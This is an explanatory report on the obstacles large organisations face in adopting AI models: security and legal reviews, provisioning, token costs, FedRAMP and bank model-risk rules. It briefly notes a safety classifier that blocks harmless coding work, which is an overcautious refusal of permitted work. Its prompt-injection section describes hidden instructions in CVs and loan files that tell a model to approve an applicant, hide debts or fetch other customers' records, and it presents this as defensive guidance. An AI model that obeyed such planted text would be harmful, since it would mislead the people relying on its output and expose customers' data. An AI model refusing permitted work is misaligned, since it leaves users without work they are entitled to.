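# Barriers to adopting AI models in large organisations: security approval, internal provisioning and inference cost

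## How an AI model reaches staff in a large organisation

Large organisations such as banks, manufacturers and government departments can rarely use a new AI model on the day its developer releases it. They must first decide whether the model is safe to use with their data. They must then arrange for it to run on infrastructure they accept, give access to the staff who want it, and pay for it each time it runs. This administrative work interests economists as well as managers because it can limit how much organisations gain from what AI models can do.

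### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. During training, its developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer. The developer pays for most of the training, while inference costs money with every request. Both run mainly on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics that can perform many calculations at once.

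Suppliers measure and price text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Suppliers often charge different prices for input, the text a user sends, and output, the model's answer. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that the user never sees, and OpenAI charges for these as output. A short answer can therefore be expensive, and a model with a lower price per token can still cost more for the whole job.

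Software uses a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Many leading models are available only through an API or the supplier's own applications. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone the licence allows can download and run it.

An agent is a system built on a model that carries out a task over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by their ability to use tools and interact with their surroundings, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent that reconciles invoices might open the files, query a database, fill in a spreadsheet and check the totals. Each step can require another request to the model, which uses more tokens. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, the agent also needs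 permission to act inside the company's systems.

### Four routes to a model

Most office workers use AI through a subscription that their employer buys for each person. The developer supplies a finished application, such as a chat window or a coding tool, and stores the prompts and answers under contract. OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' data by default, and lets Enterprise customers control how long it keeps that data. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists similar retention controls, along with audit logs and an optional encryption key that the customer controls in its own cloud.

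Employers may have to pay for seats and model usage separately. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee on new contracts covers only access, and the employer also pays for every token at API rates. Employers that buy through Anthropic's sales team are invoiced monthly for usage. Those that sign up online usually buy credit in advance, and if it runs out, nobody in the organisation can use the model until someone with billing rights buys more. Some customers still have older contracts in which a flat fee includes a usage allowance, but Anthropic moves them to the new terms at renewal.

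An organisation can also build or buy its own application and connect it directly to the developer's API. The developer still processes the data and charges for tokens. According to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI offers zero data retention on the API only to "qualifying organizations", meaning that it keeps no copy of their prompts or answers.

With a managed cloud API, an organisation uses a model through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, instead of going directly to the model's developer. The organisation usually has a contract with the provider already and pays it for the tokens. The main attraction is that the data can stay with a supplier the organisation's security staff know. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, runs each developer's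 models in AWS accounts that the developer cannot access. Microsoft likewise hosts OpenAI's models itself and gives OpenAI no access to customers' prompts, though Microsoft employees may read samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged.

Different companies can still process the data for two models in the same cloud. For models from Meta or Mistral on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the developer sets the price and licence terms, while Microsoft processes the data. In *Clarification Need*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, a customer summarises the documentation for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic processes the prompts on infrastructure it manages, and Microsoft handles identity and billing (Meyer, 2026). A security department that approves "models on Azure" as a class may therefore approve a data processor it has not examined.

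Self-hosting requires an open-weight model and GPUs, which the organisation owns or rents. The organisation pays for machines, electricity and engineers rather than tokens, even when the machines are idle. Responsibility for the data depends on where the machines are. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a customer that runs a model on dedicated virtual machines in Azure manages the infrastructure, but Microsoft's data commitments still apply. A customer that downloads the model and runs it elsewhere is itself responsible for the data. Microsoft also warns that it does not scan every model in its catalogue for weaknesses that could leak data. Self-hosting can keep prompts away from outsiders, but it leaves the organisation with security work that a supplier would otherwise do.

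### An invented request at a bank

The following case, including the bank and its figures, is fictional, but the AWS and Anthropic terms are real and date from November 2026. A team of credit analysts at a large bank uses Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, through Amazon Bedrock to summarise loan files. Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and the team asks to switch. The team's manager fills in a form stating the task, the expected benefit and who will be accountable for the results.

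The form then goes to several departments. G2, a software marketplace, interviewed 249 business professionals. An IT lead at a global finance company told G2 that a new tool there needs signatures from the responsible AI group, legal, procurement, compliance, IT security, information security and architecture.

The security team reviews the request first. Because loan files contain customers' incomes and debts, the bank has set a rule across its AWS accounts that forbids anyone to retain prompts or answers. Opus 4.8 works under that rule, but Fable 5.2 does not. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5.2, so AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them. If an account forbids retention, AWS blocks requests to the model and returns an error.

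The bank can ask for an exemption, which AWS and the developer consider together for each account and model, or it can permit retention for this one project. Permitting retention would not expose the team's existing work, because AWS retains nothing from Opus 4.8 whichever setting the customer chooses. Both options need a decision from somebody senior, so the request waits. The security officer has good reason not to hurry, because if a customer's file leaks, the officer will have to explain the decision, and the time it saved the analysts will do little to justify it.

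The legal team reviews the contract. An AI operations lead at Google told G2 that this review covers ownership of intellectual property, liability, audit rights and contractual risk. For the bank, the liability question is who bears the loss if a summary omits a debt and the bank lends too much. Storage location also matters, because if the bank lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores the retained copies in whichever region processed them, possibly in another country. The terms can also change after the lawyers have read them. In June 2026 AWS required customers to allow data to be shared with the developer before they could use certain models. By November AWS had replaced that condition with review by its own staff. Lawyers therefore have to review the terms again when they change, whether they previously refused or approved them.

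Procurement is easy in this case because the bank's contract with AWS already covers the model. If the team had asked for subscriptions from Anthropic, the buyers would have had to examine a new supplier and commit to a number of seats before anyone knew how many people would use them. Customers on the plan that Anthropic sells online cannot give up seats before the year ends.

The architecture group keeps the bank's computer systems compatible with one another. It asks how the model will connect to the loan system and whether the bank already owns something similar. The analysts mention that they would eventually like an agent to fetch the files itself, which raises the harder question of which records it may open and under whose identity. The architects will have to maintain the connection even after the team loses interest in it, so they ask for a design before they sign off.

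The finance department wants a cost estimate. The analysts handle 500 files a week, each of about 30,000 words, or 40,000 tokens. Reading every file once takes 20 million tokens, which costs $100 a week at an assumed price of $5 per million. An agent that sends the whole file back to the model at each of 20 steps would use 400 million tokens and cost $2,000 a week, not counting output tokens or any discount for repeated input. The team cannot yet say which figure is closer to what it will spend. Finance officers are used to software with a fixed annual price, but the cost of the model depends on how staff use it after approval.

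Even after everyone has signed the approval, the analysts cannot use the model until an engineer changes the retention setting, adds the model to the allowlist (the list of models that staff may use) and sets a spending limit. The engineers have their own queue of requests. If Anthropic releases another version in the meantime, somebody must decide whether the approval covers it.

In this story, each department has a defensible reason for its questions, and much of the delay comes from waiting between departments. Of the people G2 interviewed, 37 per cent said bureaucratic approvals made adoption slow, though G2 aims its research at software vendors, who want quicker approvals.

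### Approval, provisioning and cost

The bank's request met three obstacles: approval, provisioning and cost. Approval is the decision on whether staff may use a model, and with which data. Provisioning is the work of setting up hosting, accounts, permissions and connections to other systems so that staff can use the model. Cost here means the continuing expense of inference and the budgets and limits that organisations set to contain it.

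An organisation can remove one barrier and still be held up by another. *Between Policy and Practice* (2026) examines software firms where some employees have to find suitable models and check for themselves whether they are approved, which is a failure of provisioning even where approval exists. At one of those firms, the compliance department had not approved ChatGPT, but developers used it anyway and called it "private time". Cost can still prevent staff from using a model after it has been approved and provisioned. Anthropic gives administrators a running count of the working days their staff have lost to spending limits.

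Other problems, including poor data, missing skills and old software, slow adoption. Even if the bank approved the model, opened it to every analyst and paid the whole bill, some loan files might still be illegible scans, some analysts might not know how to check a summary for errors, and the loan system might be too old to accept the results. These problems overlap slightly with the three obstacles, since an old loan system also gives the architects more to worry about.

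Surveys tend to list all these causes together. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports survey answers collected in 2025 by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Among firms with more than 250 employees, 10.32 per cent gave lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, 9.31 per cent data protection, 8.12 per cent unclear legal consequences, 6.94 per cent the availability or quality of data, 6.02 per cent incompatible systems and 5.51 per cent cost. Data protection and unclear legal consequences are relevant to approval. The cost answer may include far more than inference, and provisioning is not listed as a separate reason.

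The percentages look small because of the group of firms they are calculated from. Among firms that considered AI and decided against it, 70.31 per cent lacked expertise, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), which used the same Eurostat data for 2025. Surveys rank the reasons in a fairly similar order. A euro-area study described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) also puts skills first, ahead of privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

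These answers come largely from firms that use little or no AI, so they are weak evidence about an organisation like the invented bank, which already uses one model and wants a better one. Surveys of firms that have gone further with AI also group different causes together. In a 2025 poll of 1,200 senior managers, reported by CIO Dive, the difficulties included training the models, unskilled staff, fitting AI into business processes and setting up governance. A government that read only such lists might reasonably pay for training courses, which would not help analysts who know how to use the model and are waiting for approval.

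### Why economists care about the gap

Developers usually demonstrate a model's ability on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Benchmarks do not measure productivity, the output a firm gets from its workers and equipment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice. The gap may arise partly because models can do well on test problems and badly on a firm's own work, and partly because some staff are not allowed to use them.

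Suppose an AI tool saves a fifth of the time on tasks that fill half the working week, so each user saves 10 per cent of their working time. If only 30 per cent of staff use it, the firm saves an average of 3 per cent of staff time, before the cost of tokens and reviews. If the constraint is access, the firm could gain more from the model it already has, but an economist who sees only the 3 per cent could conclude that the tool is weak and that larger gains require better models.

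Adoption figures do not show which explanation is right. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, and that workers sometimes used it where the firm had not formally adopted it. The invented firm also could not count on reaching 10 per cent by opening the tool to everyone. The first 30 per cent of staff given the tool may have been those whose work suited it best, and an hour saved raises output only if the worker has something useful to do with it.

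## Reviewing a model for security, privacy and legal risk

Approval usually follows a security review that also covers privacy, contracts and legal liability. Organisations designed these reviews for ordinary software, which usually gives the same result each time it runs. A language model can give different answers to the same question, its supplier may replace it within three months, and text hidden in a document can change its behaviour. A model running as an agent also has permission to open files or alter records, so a mistake can do more damage than a wrong answer would.

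Official guidance on these differences is incomplete. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By late October NIST had released a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive AI, but no finished controls for chatbots or agents.

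Organisations therefore write their own procedures. Google's AI operations lead described one to G2 that resembles the invented bank's. After the security and legal reviews, a named person must be willing to answer for the system.

### Classifying the use and its data

Reviewers need to know what data staff will enter, who will rely on the answers, whether the system can act by itself, and what would happen if it were wrong. They can judge little from the model's name, because the same model can draft a canteen notice or summarise medical records.

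Sensitive data is usually the main concern. Of G2's interviewees, 94 per cent talked about limits on its use. G2 classed half of the answers as a flat ban on putting such data into public models, 35 per cent as use of internal or approved tools only, and 15 per cent as conditional use, for example after staff remove names. Staff can find a ban hard to follow because personal details appear in ordinary emails and notes. Standard contracts may also treat sensitive data as rare. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) describes the transfer of sensitive data as unintended unless a user happens to include it. A hospital that plans to send patient notes every day should ask its lawyers whether that description fits.

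Once reviewers know the use and the data, they can decide how much further review a request needs. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a highly regulated organisation that sorts projects into three levels of risk. Teams with low-risk projects go ahead on their own with approved tools. Medium-risk projects run on a self-service platform where engineers have already set the controls, and only high-risk projects go to a full committee. Staff fill in a short form, and reviewers can assign a level without a meeting.

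The weakness is that the risk level depends on what the applicant writes, and a small project can grow beyond that description. A team might start by summarising public reports and add customer complaints six months later. The organisation therefore periodically checks whether the risk of approved projects has changed.

### Examining the supplier's evidence

Most customers cannot inspect a supplier's data centres, so they rely on auditors. A SOC 2 Type 2 report contains an auditor's findings on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer one for managing AI. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 among its credentials, along with standards for cloud security and privacy.

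Customers also send suppliers questionnaires, which often contain hundreds of questions and differ slightly from one customer to the next. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one for AI services. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a supplier can obtain Level 1 of the STAR for AI programme by answering the questionnaire itself, without an outside audit, while Level 2 requires certification by a third party. A reviewer who sees only the programme's logo could mistake a supplier's own answers for an audit. Anthropic and Microsoft had submitted entries by May 2026, and Microsoft had reached Level 2, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026).

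Customers have limited rights to audit a supplier themselves. OpenAI accepts an audit only where data protection law requires it, at most once a year and at the customer's expense, and may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead if the law allows. Reviewers should also check that a certificate covers the product they intend to buy. An audit of a supplier's security gives little evidence about whether the model will omit a debt from a loan summary, so the customer has to test for that.

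### Settling the contract

Whether a vendor may train on customer data is often the easiest term to settle. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on business customers' content, and OpenAI makes the same promise by default. Anthropic's consumer accounts have separate terms, so an employee who pastes a contract into a personal account does not get the protection the employer negotiated.

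Retention causes more trouble. Suppliers keep prompts and answers partly to detect misuse, some of which becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI normally keeps API data for 30 days, according to a copy of its privacy page captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Even under zero retention, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

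From the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic required businesses using its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. In August, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention and previewed an automated system that looks for misuse across related requests. OpenAI would learn the type and severity of a suspected problem without seeing the text. Willing (2026) then reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from its rule after businesses complained.

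That headline overstates Anthropic's position. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum for Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could get a temporary exemption for internal applications while Anthropic introduced a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud. A lawyer who relied on the news report could have approved the model on terms that did not apply to the organisation.

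A zero-retention agreement covers only some products. Anthropic limits it to eligible APIs, products that run on the customer's API key, and the coding tool Claude Code on Enterprise plans. The agreement does not cover the ordinary chat application.

Reviewers need the exact name of the product to establish where the data goes. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon processes the data when a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it when the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud also sells Claude in two versions, one managed by Google and the other by Anthropic. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose the region where it stores their content, but reviewers still need to ask where the model processes it.

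Suppliers also use subcontractors, and the list can change after approval. Customers who sign OpenAI's addendum give general permission for the subcontractors on its list. OpenAI announces additions, sometimes only in a blog post for customers who have not signed up for emails. Customers then have 30 days to object. If the customer and OpenAI cannot agree on a solution within another 30 days, either may end the affected service. A company that has built the model into its daily work could lose the service by objecting, so somebody needs to watch for these announcements.

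Liability terms put most of the risk of a wrong answer on the customer. Anthropic provides the service "as is", gives no warranty that answers are accurate, and makes the customer responsible for checking them. The contract caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and lost data. The invented bank would have paid $100 a week, or $5,200 a year, to have each loan file read once. If it had bought directly from Anthropic on these terms and used the service for nothing else, it could have recovered at most about $5,200 plus the cost of output tokens, even if a leak cost it millions. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms also include a cap based on 12 months' spending.

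The cap does not apply to Anthropic's promise to defend customers against claims that the model or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. The promise excludes some claims, including those that arise from changes the customer made to the output. This exception could matter because people usually edit a draft before publishing it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also exclude cases where the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing.

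Anthropic can change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes, so lawyers who take two months over a review should check that they still have the current version.

### Hidden instructions and access rights

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. This weakness differs from the database attacks that security staff have dealt with for decades. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

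A well-designed database keeps commands separate from data, so if someone types a command into the name field of a web form, the database stores it as a strange name. A language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the CV as data and training the model to give it less weight, but the model still has no firm boundary between the two. David C therefore thinks the problem may never be completely fixed. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop these attacks, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter.

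At the hypothetical bank, applicants supply some of the documents in a loan file. An applicant could add white text on a white page instructing the model to report no other debts. If the model only writes summaries, this could produce a misleading summary, which an analyst may not notice. If the model is an agent that can also search the loan system, hidden instructions might make it fetch another customer's records.

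David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He cites a rule from a discussion between two software developers that a model processing material from somebody should have no more rights than that person. An applicant has no right to search the bank's records, so an agent reading the applicant's documents should not have that right either. The bank could have ordinary software fetch that applicant's file and give the model access to nothing else. Engineers should also log what the system does, because attackers often need several attempts, and failed requests to other tools can reveal them early.

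Government advice on agents is stricter still. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the guidance as saying that organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. An agent that works through customers' loan files would be hard to reconcile with that advice, even if the bank restricted it tightly.

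### Testing and setting conditions

Because the model's answers vary, a good demonstration is weak evidence. Reviewers need a set of real cases with known answers, and they should run some of them several times. The size of the set limits what they can conclude. Suppose the bank tests the model on 100 old loan files and finds no omitted debts. A model that omits a debt from 3 per cent of files would still pass this test about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At 500 files a week, it would produce about 15 bad summaries a week. The bank would need about 300 files without an error to rule out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence. This assumes that future files resemble the old ones, which would not hold if applicants began planting instructions.

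Organisations seem to rely more on people checking a model's output than on testing the model before deployment. G2 classed 46 per cent of its interviewees' accounts as describing mandatory human review with a named person accountable, and 10 per cent as describing control through pilots or tests before deployment. In another quarter of the accounts, accountability was unclear or rested mainly on enforcement.

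Most approvals come with conditions. Reviewers may exclude some kinds of data, require a person to check every answer, let an agent read records but not change them, or set a date when permission expires. Organisations need a way to enforce these conditions. The chief information officer of the Enoch Cree Nation told G2 that the organisation's systems block any tool not on the approved list. A head of engineering at another organisation had no technical way to block or audit tools and relied on a written policy and training.

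### Approving a product, a version or a use

An approval can cover a whole product, such as every model in a cloud catalogue. Staff then get each new model as soon as the supplier adds it, but they may also get new terms that nobody has read. Approving only a specific version prevents this, but staff then have to wait for another approval for each release.

Microsoft used the narrower method with Claude Fable 5. On June 10, 2026, a day after the model's release, Reuters reported, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of it while lawyers studied the retention terms. Staff could still use other Claude models, which came with zero retention, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Employees Face Limits on Claude Fable 5, Here’s What’s Behind It*. Microsoft had already begun offering Fable 5 to its own customers.

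When a supplier releases models often, this method can leave staff without the newest version for much of the time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on August 31 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, at intervals of 83 and 70 days. If a supplier releases a version every 70 days, staff have the newest one 90 per cent of the time with a one-week review and 40 per cent with a six-week review. With a ten-week review, the next version comes out just as staff get the current one. They can keep using an older model during the review, so the loss depends on how much better the new one is at their work.

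Reviewers can also approve a use, such as summarising a bank's loan files, and set requirements that any model must meet. For each new version, they then check for changed terms and rerun the test files, without reconsidering whether the bank should summarise loans this way. However, a company with 40 approved uses has 40 sets of tests to repeat. It could reduce the work by checking the supplier's terms once per version and repeating full tests only for uses where an error would be serious.

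In a guide to company purchasing, a practitioner who writes as tonyx1998 estimates that a simple AI product from a new supplier takes four or five months to reach staff, and that a model supplier with deep access to company data takes six to twelve. Adding a new model under an existing Bedrock contract can take days, by the same account. These estimates are rough and the guide offers no data for them, but the gap is plausible because a new supplier brings a new contract and new security evidence.

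### How long reviews take

The most detailed recent figures come from an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports that 82.9 per cent of them (126 people) agreed or strongly agreed that "data security or compliance reviews have delayed AI projects" on their way into production. EMA then asked those 126 people how long the delays lasted.

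| Length of delay | Share of the 126 who reported one |
|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% |
| Weeks | 28.6% |
| 1–3 months | 37.3% |
| 4–6 months | 22.2% |
| 7–12 months | 4.8% |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% |

Two-thirds of this group, or about 55 per cent of the whole sample, reported delays of a month or more. Steffen then says that AI projects face a 66.7 per cent probability of such a delay, but the survey does not support this. The survey counted organisations that had experienced delays, so an organisation with one late project among fifty could give the same answer as one where every project was late. People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, so a neutral question might have produced a lower figure.

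EMA also asked whether respondents had seen agents "deployed in a 'diminished' state (restricted utility) because of security concerns". 42.8 per cent said this happened frequently in high-value projects and 38.8 per cent said it happened occasionally, a total of 81.6 per cent. Only respondents who had not yet tried to deploy agents with access to systems could answer "never". For everyone else, the mildest answer was "rarely", which also required them to call their review process highly streamlined.

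Some of the restrictions probably do represent lost value, which is how Steffen treats them all. But an agent that can read only one applicant's file is also in a "diminished" state, and the NCSC's technical director recommends roughly that restriction. The 81.6 per cent therefore includes organisations that followed sound advice and some that were too cautious, and the survey gives no way to separate them.

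Protegrity, which sells data security, says it commissioned the study, but its press release calls the research independent (Protegrity, 2026). When asked how valuable they would find a product that provided "AI-ready data without roadblocks", 91.5 per cent of respondents said very or extremely valuable. Steffen concludes that delays and restrictions are the largest hidden cost of AI investment, larger than computing or talent, although none of the published questions asked how much money delays cost.

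Of G2's interviewees, 37 per cent described adoption as slow because of approvals, 35 per cent were in organisations where the main difficulty was proving the tool's value, training staff or persuading colleagues, and 28 per cent described fairly quick adoption. The 37 per cent is compatible with EMA's 82.9 per cent because the two studies measured different things. EMA asked whether reviews had ever delayed a project, while G2 held open conversations of up to 30 minutes and used AI to sort the transcripts by the main source of delay. Most organisations could have had a project delayed by a review while only a minority regard reviews as their main problem. G2 also spoke to people in many kinds of job, including some at small businesses, whereas EMA's respondents worked in IT and security.

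Other vendors' surveys add little. *AI Progress Hits Pause* (Apostol, 2025) reports an AvePoint survey in which more than three-quarters of organisations had delays of "up to a year", which could mean as little as a week. The leading causes were inaccurate answers and worries about data security, and a delay caused by inaccurate answers is not necessarily a delay in review. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays*, a survey of 200 security and technology leaders, measures only the time taken to change networks and firewalls for AI, which averaged eight days from request to completion.

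The official Eurostat figures in the previous section give firms' reasons for not using AI, but not how long they wait for approval. The best independent evidence on waiting times is a single case, a global financial firm that van der Meulen and colleagues call FinCo. They interviewed 17 of its leaders in 2025 and found that a low-risk agent prototype with no sensitive data took six months to gain approval. One firm cannot show what is typical, and the researchers chose this one to illustrate a problem, but the case does show in some detail where the time went.

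### Signs of a failing review

FinCo's regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly for high-risk ones. A proposal that arrives at a random time waits two weeks on average for a monthly meeting and about six and a half weeks for a quarterly one. If the members ask for one more document, the proposal may wait another month or quarter, even when the discussion takes only ten minutes.

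Mohapatra (2026), in *Accelerating AI governance*, makes a similar point about six-week reviews. In her experience, people spend little of that time deciding, and finding a time when five of them can meet may take a week. She writes for Credo AI, which sells software for managing such reviews and so benefits if the problem is administrative. Still, her account matches the FinCo case, and any organisation can check it by recording when each reviewer receives a request and when they answer. If stages have no deadlines, a form can wait for three weeks and nobody has to notice.

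Duplicate questions are another sign. FinCo's risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each wrote their own criteria, and applicants had to satisfy each team separately. BCG's *AI risk management needs a better model* describes several departments reviewing the same submission and reaching different conclusions. If nobody has authority to settle the disagreement, the applicant has to carry messages between the departments. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 54 per cent of organisations cannot say who owns AI governance. At another financial firm, van der Meulen and colleagues found that a risk officer worked inside the project team from the first day and attended all its operations meetings. The team later passed a full audit with no findings.

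Some organisations also use one procedure for every level of risk. FinCo built an internal chat tool for safe experiments, which blocked outbound internet traffic, masked personal details and logged conversations. Employees still needed approval from the lawyers and a review committee before they could open it. Many went back to tools the firm had not approved, and the use of unapproved tools became more common than it had been before the controls existed.

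Sorting requests by risk should shorten the queue, but the evidence for this is limited. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite their centre's earlier research, in which organisations with well-developed light policies halved the average time for complex decisions. That research concerned company policy in general, and organisations that decide quickly may differ from slower ones in other ways.

A fast approval procedure can also fail if nobody controls the systems once they are approved. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 86 per cent of organisations have agents in operation, but fewer than half have corresponding controls. Measuring only the speed of decisions would not reveal this problem, so van der Meulen and colleagues recommend tracking both risk incidents and the time each decision takes.

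## Approval in government and regulated industries

Government agencies, banks and hospitals carry out the reviews described in the previous section, but they are also subject to external rules. US federal authorisation covers the security of cloud services, bank guidance covers whether a bank has good reason to trust a model's results, and health law covers who may hold a patient's data.

### Federal authorisation of cloud services

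A US federal agency may not put its data into a commercial AI service until a senior official signs an authority to operate (ATO), a formal statement that the official accepts the remaining security risk. For cloud services, most of the evidence comes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which exists so that agencies do not each have to assess the same supplier from scratch.

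On the traditional route, the supplier first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The two agree on an impact level (Low, Moderate or High) based on how much harm a leak, a corrupted record or an outage would cause. The supplier then writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control in NIST's catalogue required at that level (more than 300 at Moderate). An accredited outside assessor tests the controls, and the supplier lists any remaining faults with dates for fixing them. If the sponsoring agency's official signs off on the result, FedRAMP checks the file and lists the service for other agencies. Afterwards, the supplier reports on vulnerabilities every month and pays for a new assessment every year.

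Other agencies can reuse the file, and under a 2022 law they must presume it is adequate. Each still needs its own ATO, because FedRAMP examines only the supplier's side. The agency must connect the service to its own logins, decide which data staff may enter, and keep the records the law requires.

The traditional FedRAMP route often took more than a year, partly because it required an agency sponsor. The sponsor did much of the work while later agencies got most of the benefit, so each agency had an incentive to wait for another to sponsor. In 2025 FedRAMP began piloting a replacement called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. *AI in Action* (2025), from the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, lists an end to the sponsorship requirement for AI services among 20x's benefits.

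AI services also got a priority track in August 2025. Coalfire's *Your Express Lane to FedRAMP Authorization for AI Services* lists the entry criteria. A service needs business features such as single sign-on and role-based permissions, and must keep models trained on an agency's data separate. Its supplier must show demand from at least five large agencies or an endorsement from the government's council of chief information officers. According to GSA (2025), the service must also be on GSA's purchasing schedule and able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of qualifying. The demand test saves reviewers from assessing products agencies don't want, but it favours suppliers that agencies already know.

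FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its priority list and planned to complete its authorisation at the Low level by early November 2025. On December 31, GSA still expected the first three authorisations on the AI track in January. A government shutdown in October and November may explain part of the delay. OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, 2026, eight months after GSA announced the track.

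That is quicker than the old route, but the supplier was well known and had special help from FedRAMP, so others may not be as quick. The authorisation covers a service rather than a single version of a model, so an agency does not have to start again at each release, though the supplier must report significant changes.

### Model risk at banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and estimate losses. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models known as SR 11-7. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

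Under SR 11-7, validators examined whether the model's design made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what later happened. The regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, had no stake in its success and had enough authority to get it changed. Banks kept an inventory of their models and applied the guidance to models they bought as well as those they built.

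On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the previous guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the new guidance excludes generative AI and agents but still covers other AI models. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that, as of July, the agencies were planning to ask for information on the excluded systems.

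A bank that wants to use Claude or ChatGPT therefore has no dedicated federal guidance on how to validate it. The bank must still operate safely and meet its duties to borrowers, including giving specific reasons for refusing credit. The absence of the old guidance could let a bold bank move faster, but it may slow a cautious one, because its validators have no document that sets out when they have done enough.

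The methods in SR 11-7 are hard to apply to a general-purpose model from an outside supplier. A validator can read the formula behind a credit score and question how much weight it gives to missed payments. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their models' parameters or most of their training data, so the validator cannot examine the design in the same way. The supplier's benchmarks also test the model on tasks other than the bank's own.

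Comparing predictions with outcomes is also difficult. If a credit model predicts that 3 per cent of a group will default, the bank can wait a year and count the defaults. A summary of a loan file has no later event to check it against, so somebody must read the file and decide what the summary should have included. At 250 words a minute, a 30,000-word file takes two hours. The invented bank would need 300 files to rule out a 1 per cent rate of omitted debts, which would take one analyst 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The bank can reuse the answers for the next version, so the first validation takes by far the most work.

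Monitoring has to allow for changes that the supplier makes around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a change made after the US government had forced the model offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic added a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked harmless coding and debugging work more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A bank that had validated Fable 5 for checking its software would then get some answers from a different model.

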